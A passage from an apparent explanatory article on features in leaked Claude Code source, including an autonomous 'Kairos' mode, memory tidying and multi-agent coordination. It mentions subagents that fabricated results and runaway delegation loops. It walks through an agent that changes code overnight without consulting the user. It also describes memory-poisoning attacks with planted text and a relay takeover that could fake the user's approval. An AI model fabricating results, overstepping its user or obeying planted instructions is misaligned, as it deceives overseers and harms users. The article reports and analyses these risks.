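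The fifth, the main assistant module, is the most serious gap. It supplied an extra instruction that the program added to the system prompt whenever Kairos was on. That text could have tightened or loosened the rules in the leaked instruction. The map also lists no source file for the push-notification or pull-request tools, only their names, flags and purposes.

Engineer's Codex calls the mode "fully built". This is only a guess, though a reasonable one given how much code was written around the missing parts. The gaps suggest that people were reading text from the source map, not a complete archive of the project.

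### A test that fails at night

Suppose Priya maintains an online shop's checkout code. At six in the evening she starts Kairos on an office computer. On the first tick, Claude greets her and asks what to work on. She tells it to keep the tests passing and goes home.

At 2:10 a.m. a colleague in another country changes how the shop handles discounts. The next tick arrives at 2:15. The terminal is not in focus, so Claude is instructed to lean toward acting alone. It downloads the change and starts the tests, which take six minutes. After 15 seconds the program moves the tests into the background, and Claude goes to sleep.

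One of the tests fails. A $19.90 order with a 15% discount comes to $16.915, which the test expects the shop to round up to $16.92, but the new code charges $16.91. Claude can make the code round up again, or it can change the test in case the colleague meant to round down. Nothing in the project shows which the colleague intended. Claude has been told to choose, so it restores the old rounding, runs the tests again and commits the fix.

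It then adds the failure and its decision to the log, sends Priya a two-line message through Brief and calls Sleep. It could also send a push notification, but the time given in the tick should make that less likely.

When Priya sits down at nine and brings the terminal window into focus, Claude should start consulting her again. If the colleague did mean to round down, Priya can undo the commit with one command, but she will only know to do so if Claude's message mentioned that there was a choice.

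The fix is still on the office computer. Claude Code Internals says Kairos also pushed its commits (uploaded them to the shared project), but the leaked instruction covers only committing.

Priya was also right to use a computer that stays on. The code that sends ticks was in the program on the user's machine, so a sleeping laptop would have sent none. Engineer's Codex writes that a user could close a laptop on Friday and find on Monday that Kairos had been working the whole time, but that would require the laptop to stay awake.

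### Judgment, approval and records

The most quoted line of the instruction told Claude to act on its "best judgment rather than asking for confirmation". Another article titled *Claude Code Source Leak* stressed that this differs from telling Claude to suggest actions. Engineer's Codex made the more useful point that such an agent needs a different sort of trust. Users of ordinary Claude Code have to trust it to do a job well, and with Kairos they also have to trust it to choose the job. For example, Claude could be wrong to change Priya's rounding even if it repaired it perfectly.

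The instruction only affects what the model chooses to ask. Claude Code has a separate permission system that can hold up a command until the user agrees. Some readers took the instruction to mean that nobody would approve anything. Claude Code Internals, for instance, says there are "no prompts or confirmations" when the user is away. But none of these accounts shows that Kairos switched the permission system off.

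Anthropic had also written a way for users to give Claude permission by phone. When Claude needed approval, the program would send the request to the user's messaging app with a five-letter code, and the user would reply with "yes" and the code. The codes leave out the letter l, presumably because it looks like a 1. There are still about 9.8 million possible codes (25⁵), so a stray "yes" would be very unlikely to approve the wrong command. The feature had its own runtime flag, off by default.

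Its weak point is the software that relays the messages. Anthropic keeps a list of approved relays, but according to the map, anyone who took over one of them could fake the user's approval. People who approve a command on their phone late at night may also not read it carefully.

The code contained several other restrictions:

- Kairos would start only in a folder that the user had marked as trusted, and a helper session that Claude had started could not turn it on.
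- Anthropic's servers could refuse it to an account, although a start-up option called `--assistant` skipped that check.
- Scheduled jobs expired after seven days by default, according to *KAIROS*, so a forgotten one would not run for ever.
- A channel had to pass seven checks before its messages reached Claude. In a managed organization, an administrator had to allow channels first.

The daily log would have made the agent easier to supervise, but it would also have recorded a good deal about the user, such as when they started work and which jobs they put off. The log was stored on the user's own computer. The program added a label to its usage statistics whenever Kairos was active, including those sent to Datadog, a monitoring service, but nothing in the map indicates that the log's contents were sent there.

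### Routines

Anthropic released routines as a research preview on 14 April, two weeks after the leak. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine as a saved prompt, with the code and connectors it needs. A routine runs on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens on GitHub. It runs on Anthropic's servers, so the user's laptop can be closed.

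Priya could have used a routine to run the tests every night, attempt a fix and open a draft pull request for her to read in the morning. That would have given her most of what she wanted from Kairos and left Claude less discretion, because she would have decided in advance what the job was and what started it, and no tick would prompt Claude to look for other work. Claude still works alone once a routine has started, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Claude Code gets automated 'routines' and a desktop makeover* (2026) went too far in saying that routines automate tasks "without relying on autonomous artificial intelligence agents".

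At launch, Pro users could run 5 routines a day, Max users 15, and Team and Enterprise users 25, with more available as extra usage. An agent that woke up every five minutes would reach the 25-run limit in about two hours.

Routines seem to have developed from a feature in the leaked code called remote triggers. *KAIROS* lists the server addresses for creating and running these triggers, which begin with `/v1/code/triggers`. *Claude Code Routines* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example call to a released routine, whose identifier begins with `trig_`. The example's version label is dated 1 April, the day after the leak, so Anthropic had almost certainly been working on routines before the leak.

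It is less clear whether remote triggers were part of Kairos. *KAIROS* presents them as a component of Kairos, but the map shows the related scheduling tools behind a separate compile-time flag, `AGENT_TRIGGERS`, and a runtime flag named `tengu_kairos_cron`. Some of the scheduling was already public. In its report on a Claude launch in late March, VentureBeat quoted a user who said that the `/schedule` command had "just dropped", and Anthropic turned tasks made with that command into routines. Most likely, Anthropic built one scheduling system, planned to use it in Kairos, and released it to customers first.

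### Claude Tag

Claude Tag, released on 23 June, lets people in a company's Slack channels give Claude work by writing @Claude in a message. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Claude can also schedule tasks for itself and work on a project for hours or days. If a team turns on "ambient" behavior, Claude also posts without being asked, to share relevant information from other channels or follow up on a task with no recent activity.

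The ambient examples in the announcement are all messages. They show milder initiative than Kairos, where Claude was instructed to go ahead and change code. An unnecessary change to Priya's checkout could charge customers the wrong price, which is worse than an unnecessary reminder that wastes a minute of someone's time.

Claude Tag also has clearer supervision than Kairos. Administrators choose which tools and data Claude can use in each channel. They can also cap spending, which Fortune (2026) saw as a likely response to worries about the cost of AI tools. They can read a log of everything Claude has done and who requested each task, whereas in Kairos the agent kept the log itself.

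Claude's decisions about when to speak in Slack apparently needed more work. At first, Claude judged each message separately. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), published in August, says that Claude now also considers the rest of the channel, its memory and the team's standing instructions, and that its decisions are roughly 30% better. According to Anthropic, teams can also adjust how proactive Claude is, and at the lowest setting it replies only when someone tags it. Kairos would also have had to decide at every tick whether to speak.

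Anthropic calls Claude Tag "the beginning of an evolution of Claude Code" and says it makes the model "even more proactive". Both phrases could describe Kairos, but also many other projects. Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), told Reuters that "a lot of the capabilities did exist" before Claude Tag, in a remark that Quartz (2026) repeated. She may have meant Kairos, but her description also fits routines and the older Slack app that Claude Tag replaced.

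Anthropic's staff were already using an internal version heavily. The announcement says it created 65% of the product team's code, while Quartz reports that it reviewed and merged 65% of the team's changes.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet for Pro and Max subscribers on 21 October. Its release notes describe a new app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent". CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) reported that people had to join a waitlist. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, the agent handles the user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, and messages the user when something needs their attention.

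Duet is the product that behaves most like Kairos. It assists one person, works between that person's messages, and can contact them first. But *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) presents it as a tool for professionals in general, and it mainly handles email and appointments instead of code. It also doesn't need a tick loop to behave this way, since a new email could wake an agent as well as a timer could.

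### Descent or likeness

| Function | Kairos, in the leaked code | Routines | Claude Tag | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | Ticks, schedules, messages and pull requests | A schedule, a call from another program or a GitHub event | A tag in Slack, Claude's own schedule or ambient behavior | A message from the user, or Claude's own initiative |
| Does it look for work? | Yes, including changes to code | No | Yes, mainly to inform and remind people | Yes, in email, calendars and follow-ups |
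| Where people use it | A terminal, with optional messaging apps | Claude Code on the web or in a terminal | Slack | A separate app |
| How it reports | Brief messages, push notifications and files | Pull requests, comments or posts, depending on the prompt | Slack threads and direct messages | Messages to the user |
| Who could get it | No customers | Paid plans | Team and Enterprise plans | Pro and Max plans, with a waitlist |

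Some parts of Kairos reached customers separately, before or after the leak. The map lists `KAIROS_CHANNELS` as "external: true", which suggests that channels were already in the public version of Claude Code when the code leaked. The pull-request tool closely resembles GitHub routines, where Claude opens a session for each pull request and keeps sending new comments and test failures to that session.

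In May, Anthropic described Claude Code sessions that keep running without a terminal attached, although a person still gives each one its task. In July, it moved Cowork sessions to remote servers so that work would continue after the user closed their laptop. Users could therefore get the weekend of unattended work that Engineer's Codex imagined for Kairos, but in Cowork rather than Claude Code.

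The closest match in wording to the Kairos instruction, which begins "You are running autonomously", is a paragraph Milco quoted from the system prompt of the released Claude Code, which begins "You are operating autonomously". Milco quoted it in *Proceed Without Asking*, a complaint that Claude Code kept going off in directions nobody had approved. Milco got the text from Claude itself, and models sometimes misquote their instructions. The quoted paragraph is about finishing a task the user has already set, without stopping to ask questions, whereas the Kairos instruction also tells Claude to look for new work.

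Anthropic's release notes from late 2025 to mid-November 2026 don't mention Kairos, and neither do the announcements of routines and Claude Tag. This is weak evidence against a connection, because companies seldom use internal names in public. Routines probably share some code with Kairos, since the two have matching identifiers and a shared scheduler. No similar evidence links Kairos to Claude Tag or Duet.

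Anthropic also had reasons to build both that were unrelated to Kairos. Fortune noted that other companies were already selling agents that work like virtual employees when Claude Tag came out, and Engineer's Codex had described Kairos itself as a response to OpenClaw, another always-on agent. If Claude Tag does contain a tick loop, outsiders are unlikely to find it the way they found Kairos, since people don't install Claude Tag on their own machines.

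## autoDream, which tidies saved memory

autoDream is a background process in Claude Code that tidies the notes Claude has saved about a project. *Inside Claude Code* presents it as part of Kairos, but the two are separate. A comment in the leaked prompt file, which *source dump of claude code* reproduces, explains that Anthropic's engineers moved the instructions into their own file "so auto-dream ships independently of KAIROS".

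### Why saved notes need tidying

Each Claude Code session starts without any memory of the last one, so Claude saves notes as it works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, these cover the user's preferences and corrections, current work on the project, and where to find outside information. Each note has its own file and a line in the index, `MEMORY.md`. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, a new session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the other files when it needs them.

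In the leaked code, a separate process saves new notes at the end of each turn. According to *How Claude Dreams*, it looks only at the latest messages, so over time the notes repeat and contradict each other. Duplicates fill up the index and can push useful lines past the cutoff. Contradictions make Claude less decisive and, according to *Claude Code AutoDream Tested*, lead it to offer two options in some answers where it used to give one.

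### When it runs

Each time Claude finishes a turn, the program checks three conditions:

- At least 24 hours have passed since the last run.
- The user has worked in at least five sessions since then.
- No other copy of Claude Code is already tidying the same project's memory.

The figures 24 and five are the program's defaults, and Anthropic could change them from its servers.

Suppose autoDream last tidied the memory for Priya's online shop at 10:00 on Monday 6 April 2026. By 15:00 on Wednesday, 53 hours have passed and no other run is in progress, but she has worked in only three sessions, so autoDream doesn't run. By Friday morning she has finished six sessions, and autoDream starts when Claude completes its first reply in her next one.

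The 24-hour wait counts from the last run, however busy Priya has been since, although *Claude Code Source Leak* describes it as "24 hours of silence". The comparison with sleep is also loose, because the check follows a turn. A run therefore starts while somebody is using Claude Code, and none starts overnight if everyone has gone home.

The program uses a lock file to prevent two runs at once. Before starting a run, a copy of Claude Code writes its process ID to the file, then reads it back in case another copy has overwritten it. Other copies wait while that process is running, for up to an hour. The file's modification time also records when the last run happened. If a run fails, the program sets this time back so it can try again soon.

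After a crash, the program could not do that. *Dream* says another copy can take over the lock after an hour, but the modification time would still make the last run look recent, so the next attempt would probably come a day later.

### The four phases

autoDream gives the work to a subagent, whose instructions have four phases:

1. **Look over the files.** Claude lists the memory folder, reads the index and skims the notes, so that it can improve them instead of adding duplicates.
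2. **Gather what is new.** It reads Kairos's daily logs, if there are any, and looks for notes that no longer match the project's code. It can also search transcripts of past sessions, but only for specific terms.
3. **Merge and correct.** It adds new information to existing notes, replaces words such as "yesterday" with dates, and deletes facts that it has found to be wrong.
4. **Prune and index.** It removes index lines for outdated notes, shortens long ones and adds any that are missing. The index must stay under 200 lines and about 25 KB.

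Each index line should be under about 150 characters. Two hundred lines of that length would come to 30 KB, so a full index has to average about 125 characters a line to stay within the size limit. The limits match what a new session loads, so Claude can read a tidy index in full at the start.

In the second phase, Claude searches transcripts selectively because they can be enormous. Its instructions are to "Look only for things you already suspect matter." If Priya once mentioned a preference that the note-taking process missed, Claude is unlikely to search for it.

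The subagent can read the whole project, but it can run only shell commands that change nothing, such as `ls` and `grep`. It can write only in the memory folder. It cannot delete a file there, although *How Claude Dreams* points out that it can empty one. A bad run could therefore damage Priya's notes but not her code. Afterwards, she sees only a short message such as "Improved 2 memories".

### A contradiction before and after

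Priya's shop used to round discounted prices up, and then a colleague changed the rule. Claude saved a note each time. A successful run would leave one:

| | Before | After the run on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout_prices.md` | "Discounted prices round up to the next cent." | "Discounted prices round down to the cent since 8 April 2026." |
| `discount_change.md`, saved on 9 April | "Changed yesterday: discounted prices now round down." | Empty |
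| Lines in the index | Two | One |

To turn "yesterday" into 8 April, Claude needs the date it wrote the second note. The file's modification date would normally match, but would be wrong if something had changed the file since. Anthropic later made Claude Code record the time of writing inside each note, but that time can also be wrong if Claude rewrites the note for another reason.

### Lost and invented memories

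The merge in the table could also be a mistake. If the older rule still applied to gift cards but the first note didn't mention them, Claude would have deleted a true fact. In later sessions it would see one rule, stated without exceptions, and no sign that there had been another. Claude could also invent a detail while merging two notes, and in later sessions treat it as something Priya had said.

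Such errors may last, because the next run starts from the altered notes, and the evidence for a correction may be gone, since Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period. Claude can check a note about the code against the code itself, but it has no such check for a note about what Priya prefers. *How Claude Dreams* is therefore too optimistic when it argues that these errors do no lasting harm because the next run examines the same files and may correct them.

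Repeated rewriting can also make good notes worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

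They also let several models manage their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of a set of puzzles without memory. With memory, its score peaked at 58% and fell to 48% by the 400th step, so its notes still helped, but less than before.

In another test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 43% when it rewrote its existing notes, 64% when it could only add and delete them, and 77% when it kept the original records and wrote no lessons. autoDream's instructions are to merge new information into existing notes, which is similar to rewriting, the lowest-scoring method. Any damage would probably be slower, though, because autoDream runs at most once a day by default, while the model in the test updated its notes after every puzzle. A fact such as which way prices round is also easier to preserve than a strategy for solving puzzles.

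Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, give examples of errors made in a single update. One memory system moved Voltaire to the 17th century, and another dropped the dates of a split and a reunification. They trained a model using a second model that checked each update for lost, damaged and invented facts. Their system damaged 79% fewer facts and lost 40% fewer than the best earlier system for each type of error. Published accounts of autoDream don't mention a similar check.

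### Planted text

Claude may also read an attacker's instructions in a web page or file and save them in the notes as if they were the user's wishes. Cisco showed that an attacker could tamper with Claude Code's memory so that Claude gave insecure advice in every later session. Anthropic changed the system prompt in version 2.1.50, before the leak, to stop this. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes the change as a patch for that specific method.

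Other memory systems have this problem too. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five, none of them Anthropic's, by planting one piece of text in an early task and observing what agents did in later ones. Depending on the system, simple planted text affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the text had less effect, and in one system it had none.

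In all five systems, the planted text also spread into new or rewritten notes. autoDream could likewise merge it into a genuine note, where Priya would be less likely to notice it. autoDream could also remove the text if it contradicted the code. The subagent's limited permissions would prevent most harm during the run, but in the next ordinary session Claude Code would read the note with all its usual tools available.

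### A switch that did not work

People knew about autoDream before the leak. On 26 March, Tessl reported that users had found a switch for it on the `/memory` screen, around version 2.1.83. *Does Claude Code Need Sleep* shows the screen reading "Auto-dream: off · never" and says that the user could not turn it on. *Claude Code /dream* (2026) described the four phases and the 24-hour and five-session conditions by 29 March. The leak mainly confirmed these details and added the code behind them.

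Accounts conflict on whether users could start a run by typing `/dream`. *Claude Code Memory 2.0* cites a bug report in which the command returned "Unknown skill", while *Claude Code AutoDream Tested* says it worked. Both may be right. According to the comment in the prompt file, the command's code was behind a compile-time flag, so the public program would have lacked it. But the prompt was already on GitHub, and users could install it as a custom command.

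In September 2026, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's memory still did not mention autoDream, but it described a simpler kind of tidying. When Claude writes to the index, the program measures the file and, if it is near the limit, reminds Claude to shorten it and to merge or drop outdated entries. If the index is over the limit, Claude gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the file. This does much of what autoDream's last phase does, but it does not make Claude check the notes for contradictions. Anthropic may have turned autoDream on for some users anyway, since it is behind a runtime flag.

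### Dreaming in Managed Agents

Anthropic did release a similar feature, called "dreaming", for a different product. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported on 6 May that Anthropic had added it that day to Managed Agents, a service that lets developers build agents and run them on Anthropic's systems. The feature was still a research preview in mid-November.

According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, the feature exists because agents' notes accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, which is also the reason for autoDream. The two features differ mainly in where the result goes.

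| | autoDream, in the leaked code | Dreaming in Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The three conditions, checked after a turn | A request from the developer's program |
| What Claude reads | One project's notes, its code and selected parts of transcripts | One memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions |
| Where Claude writes | In the existing notes | In a new memory store |
| How to reject the result | Correct the notes by hand | Delete the new store and keep the old one |
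| How long it takes | Not known | Minutes to a few hours |

Dreaming leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer who finds that Claude has lost the gift-card rule can go back to that store. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) says the feature's deletions are permanent, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation. Even with the old store intact, a developer who starts each run from the previous run's new store and never checks the results would repeat the rewriting that made GPT-5.4 worse.

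Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls dreaming a "scheduled process" and says developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. The documentation, however, describes only a job that a developer's program requests, and *ZenBrain* (2026) also notes this difference. A developer could schedule dreaming by having the program make the request at regular times.

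Anthropic also reports that the completion rate of agents at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, rose about sixfold in tests with dreaming. The starting rate must have been about 17% or less, so the agents were failing at most of these tasks before. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or say how much of the gain came from memory alone.

### Changes to memory in the Claude app

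The Claude app's memory is separate from Claude Code's project notes. Until 10 July 2026, it relied on a summary that Claude updated daily. Anthropic then replaced the summary with entries sorted into categories, which Claude reads and updates during conversations. Claude can now correct one entry without rewriting the rest.

This was almost the reverse of autoDream, since Anthropic replaced a regular rewrite with small changes made along the way. Anthropic's explanation of dreaming says that small changes are how agents' notes become cluttered, but the company's release notes don't mention a tidying process for the app.

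Users can do some of the tidying themselves. On 25 August, Anthropic extended the app's memory to Cowork and listed everything Claude remembers on a settings page, where users can edit or delete each item. Claude leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

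## Ultraplan and coordinator mode, which split work between sessions

Ultraplan and coordinator mode split a large programming job between Claude sessions. With Ultraplan, a session on Anthropic's servers plans the job while the user's terminal stays free for other work. In coordinator mode, one session gives parts of the job to several others and decides what they should do next. Anthropic released Ultraplan about a week after the leak and removed it in August 2026. The company does not appear to have released coordinator mode, though it has since given customers other ways to run many agents at once.

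### From the terminal to the browser and back

Kuberwastaken found this sequence in the leaked code:

1. Claude Code identifies a task that needs a lot of planning.
2. It starts a remote session running Opus 4.6, which has up to 30 minutes to write a plan.
3. The program in the user's terminal checks every three seconds for a result.
4. The user watches the planning in a browser and approves or rejects the plan there.
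5. After approval, the plan can return to the session in the terminal.

The program would make about 600 of these checks in a session that lasted the full half hour. They should use almost no computing power, because the program only checks with a server whether the plan is ready, whereas a Kairos tick runs the model.

The program read the planning model from the setting `tengu_ultraplan_model`, so Anthropic could have switched Ultraplan to a newer model from its servers. In the last step, the marker `__ULTRAPLAN_TELEPORT_LOCAL__` signaled the terminal to take over the plan. The word "local" suggests that the user could also leave the work on the server, and the released version offered both choices.

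*Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* gives the same details, but the wording is so similar that it is probably not based on a separate reading of the code. Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026), the note that introduced Ultraplan to users, is better confirmation. It describes the cloud session, the review in a browser and the two ways to carry out the plan, but does not mention the 30-minute limit, the three-second checks or the model.

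The first step had changed by then, or Kuberwastaken had misread it. In the released version, the user decided when to use Ultraplan, either by typing `/ultraplan` and a description of the task or by including the word "ultraplan" in an ordinary request. The user could also send an existing plan from a local session to the cloud for more work.

Users reviewing a plan could comment on individual sections, react with emoji and ask for revisions, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Ultraplan feature moves task planning to the cloud*. VibecodedThis reports that if they ran the plan in the cloud, they got a list of the changes and a button to open a pull request. They could also save the plan without running it, according to claudefa.st.

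### Why the plan comes first

Claude Code already had a plan mode, in which Claude studies the code and proposes a plan but changes nothing until the user approves. Ultraplan ran that mode on a server.

Planning separately is useful mainly because a plan is easy to correct. If Claude has misunderstood the job, the user can fix one paragraph instead of undoing edits in 40 files. *Claude Code's Ultraplan Bridges the Gap Between Planning and Execution* describes it as most useful for large migrations and for reorganizing services, where an early mistake affects everything after it. A session that isn't allowed to change code is also fairly safe to leave unattended for half an hour.

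The remote session's disadvantage was that it worked from a copy of the project on GitHub. VibecodedThis sensibly recommends bringing the plan back to the terminal when the work needs tools or internal software that exist only on the user's side, but the remote session would still have had to write the plan without them. And if the user spent the half hour editing the same files in the terminal, the finished plan would describe outdated code.

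### Four phases and several workers

Coordinator mode turns the main session into a manager. The other sessions, called workers, do most of the reading and all of the programming. Kuberwastaken lists four phases:

| Phase | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Several workers at once | They find the relevant files and investigate the problem |
| Synthesis | The coordinator | It reads their reports and writes instructions for the change |
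| Implementation | Workers | They make the changes and commit them |
| Verification | Workers | They test whether the changes work |

Workers report to the coordinator in messages with a fixed format. The coordinator can start a worker without waiting for another to finish, and its instructions call parallel work "your superpower". Three independent investigations that take ten minutes each should therefore finish in about ten minutes instead of 30.

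A second benefit is that each worker has its own limited working memory. A worker can read 40 files and send back half a page, which leaves room in the coordinator's memory for the whole job.

Parallel workers can also interfere with each other, for instance by editing the same file. Before the leak, Claude Code could already avoid this by letting each subagent work in a temporary copy of the project, a feature added on 19 February according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). A person or an agent still has to combine the copies afterwards.

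Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_COORDINATOR_MODE=1` before starting the program would supposedly turn on coordinator mode. This would have done nothing in the public version, because coordinator mode was behind a compile-time flag.

### "Based on your findings"

The instructions forbid the coordinator from telling a worker to act "based on your findings". The coordinator has to read the findings itself and specify exactly what to do.

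The worker that makes the change may not have done the research, in which case "your findings" in the forbidden phrase refers to nothing it has seen. Even a worker that did the research knows only its own part of the problem. The coordinator is the only session that receives every report, so it is best placed to notice when two of them disagree.

Anthropic had to address similar problems in the subagents that customers were using. A change on 7 July made subagents less likely to pass their whole task to another subagent. On 15 July, Anthropic reported that Claude now waited for background agents to finish "instead of fabricating results". A rule in the coordinator's instructions might have reduced both problems, but a model can break such a rule, and the leaked code does not show how often that happened.

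Workers could also share information through a scratch folder, which had its own runtime flag, `tengu_scratch`. For example, one worker might save a list of every file that uses an old library, and the others could read it there instead of each getting a copy through the coordinator. But if the list left out a file, all the workers that relied on it could miss that file.

### A new payment library

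Suppose Priya wants to move her online shop to a new version of its payment library, the code that charges customers' cards. The new version accepts amounts in whole cents instead of dollars. The shop uses the library in its checkout and refund code.

With Ultraplan, she types `/ultraplan move the shop to the new payment library` and goes back to answering a customer's question. Twenty minutes later the plan is ready in her browser. Its second section proposes converting every price in the database to cents.

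Priya knows that her accountant's monthly report reads those prices in dollars. Nothing in the project mentions the report, so Claude could not have known. She comments on that section, and Claude revises the plan to leave the database unchanged and convert each amount just before it reaches the library. She approves the new plan and has the terminal session carry it out, because the key to the library's test system is only on her computer.

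In coordinator mode, Priya describes the same job, and three workers start on it at the same time. One looks for every use of the old library, one reads the new version's documentation, and one examines the shop's tests. The coordinator then has to write instructions for two more workers, one for checkout and one for refunds.

Suppose the coordinator tells the checkout and refunds workers only to convert dollars to cents. Many programming languages store 19.99 as a number slightly below 19.99, and multiplying it by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998. If the checkout worker drops everything after the decimal point, the customer pays $19.98. If the refunds worker rounds to the nearest cent, a customer who returns the item gets $19.99, so the shop loses a cent on each return even though both workers followed their instructions.

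An exact instruction would name the function to change in each file and tell both workers to round to the nearest cent. In the last phase, another worker could buy and return a $19.99 item in the test system and compare the charge with the refund. That would catch the missing cent if the coordinator's instructions had been inexact.

None of the four phases includes a step for consulting Priya. The coordinator might have decided to convert the database, and she would not have found out until the work was finished, or later. Claude Code's permission prompts might have stopped the command that changed the database, but a prompt about one command is a poor way to learn that the whole approach is wrong. With Ultraplan, she could object to the conversion when she reviewed the plan, before it was carried out.

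### Agent teams were already public

Kuberwastaken described agent teams together with coordinator mode, but Anthropic had already released agent teams on 5 February, almost eight weeks before the leak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 brings 1M token context and agent teams* reported them as part of that day's model launch. They were a research preview that users had to turn on with a setting, and Anthropic warned that they used a lot of tokens, the small pieces of text it uses to measure and charge for a model's work.

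Like fast mode, agent teams still had a `tengu_` flag in the leaked code, `tengu_amber_flint`, although customers could already use them.

The two designs overlap, since a team also has a lead, but a team's other members are sessions that the user can visit. They can run in separate, color-coded panes of a split terminal window, and from February users could move between teammates with a keyboard shortcut. Priya could therefore check on the teammate working on refunds. In coordinator mode, as Kuberwastaken describes it, the coordinator does that supervision, and its instructions set out a fixed order of work.

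Teams also depended on good reporting. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists a fix for a bug in which a teammate's final answer never reached the lead. The lead received only a notice that the teammate was available, which was not enough information to write exact instructions.

Several other parts of the two leaked modes were public by the end of March. Customers had plan mode, subagents and remote sessions, and people using Claude Code in the VS Code editor had been able to comment on plans since 6 March. The leak mainly revealed how Anthropic meant to combine these parts, and especially the coordinator's instructions.

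### Four months of Ultraplan

Some users had Ultraplan before Anthropic publicized it. On 5 April, Ahmed (2026) published *I Tested Claude Code's Ultra Plan*, a trial of the command with ten prompts, after first hearing about it from a friend. Anthropic introduced Ultraplan as a research preview in its notes for 6–10 April. The feature required Claude Code version 2.1.91, only three version numbers after the leaked one, so it must have been close to ready on 31 March.

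Users also needed a GitHub repository and an account for Claude Code on the web. The Decoder reports that Ultraplan did not work for people using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, and that it used about as many tokens as ordinary plan mode. VibecodedThis says Ultraplan required a Pro or Max subscription. That may be too narrow, because Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) mentions hiding one of the Ultraplan options from users whose organization could not reach Claude Code on the web, which suggests that some organizations could use Ultraplan.

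At first, people had to set up a cloud environment on the web to try the command. From 10 April, Claude Code created one automatically. A week later, Anthropic fixed a bug that left the link to the remote session out of the transcript. The missing link probably annoyed users, since the feature's main attraction was reviewing the plan in a browser.

On 4 August, Anthropic removed Ultraplan. Anthropic's *Ultraplan is no longer available* says the command, the keyword and the option for refining a local plan are gone. It recommends plan mode for planning on the user's own machine and cloud sessions for reviewing work in a browser. It gives only the general explanation that research previews may change or disappear in response to feedback.

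Ultraplan had probably lost much of its advantage by then. It had let users keep using the terminal during a long job, but Claude Code's desktop redesign in April made it easier to manage several sessions at once. In May, Anthropic added a similar list of sessions to the terminal. From 17 July, users could also copy a conversation into a background session and keep working in the original. Ultraplan's remaining advantage was a better page for discussing a plan, which may not have justified a separate command.

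Anthropic kept a related feature, `/ultrareview`, and was still updating it at the end of October. Released on 16 April, it sends finished code to the cloud, where several agents look for bugs and criticize each other's results. Reviewing may suit a group of remote agents better than planning does, since each agent can check a different part of the code, while a plan has to fit together as a whole.

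### Many agents at once

Anthropic's changelog entries from February to August do not mention coordinator mode. But on 28 May, Anthropic released dynamic workflows, which do a similar job on a larger scale. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) describes them as scripts that Claude writes to direct dozens to hundreds of subagents.

In coordinator mode, the model has to decide what to do next after each report. A script can settle much of that in advance. For example, it can start one agent for each of 200 files, wait for them all to finish, and then start the tests. This should be more predictable when the job consists of many similar pieces. Coordinator mode seems better suited to a job like Priya's, where the research might change what needs doing.

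In June, Anthropic let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. If every agent started five more, five levels would contain 3,905 agents. On 17 July, Anthropic limited a session to 200 subagents in total, to stop what it called "runaway delegation loops". Four days later, it turned nesting off by default and allowed only 20 subagents to run at the same time.

Anthropic soon relaxed the stricter rules. On 24 July it allowed nesting again, to a depth of three, and on 7 August it removed the total limit of 200 while keeping the limits on depth and on how many agents can run at once. Since 24 July, Claude has also had a default guideline to use fewer than 15 agents in a workflow, which users can change and the program does not enforce.

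Anthropic also changed how subagents get permission. Before 22 June, if a background subagent needed permission for something, Claude Code automatically refused. After that, the request appeared in the user's main session with the subagent's name. Since 1 July, subagents have treated messages from the agent that started them as directions for the task, but never as the user's approval. Under these rules, Priya's coordinator could have told a worker to convert the database, but could not have given permission on her behalf.

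In August, Anthropic added messages between separate Claude Code sessions, so one session could pass on a finding or decision to another without the user having to explain it again. Unlike the workers in coordinator mode, these sessions can work on different jobs. Priya might have one session working on the shop and another on its phone app, and the first could send the second a message that payments are now in cents.

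Developers who build their own agents got similar abilities in May, when Anthropic added multi-agent orchestration to Managed Agents, the hosted service that also has dreaming. The developer decides how much the agents may do without asking. Since 4 November, Claude Code's setup guide for the service has applied a policy called "Judge risky actions" to a new agent's built-in tools, unless the developer asks for them to run without any check.

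## Buddy, a pet in the terminal

Buddy was a small animal made of text characters that sat beside Claude Code's input box and sometimes commented on the user's work. Anthropic released it on 1 April 2026, the day after the leak, and it disappeared about a week later. Ultraplan also reached customers soon after the leak and later disappeared, but it lasted longer.

Buddy is easier to check than most of the features found in the leak, because the leaked files contain most of its code and users soon had pets to compare with it. Many reports still got details wrong, including the list of animals.

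### How users got their animals

Users could not choose an animal or try again for a better one. The program worked out each pet from the user's ID, in steps that *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* (2026), an analysis of the leaked files, describes:

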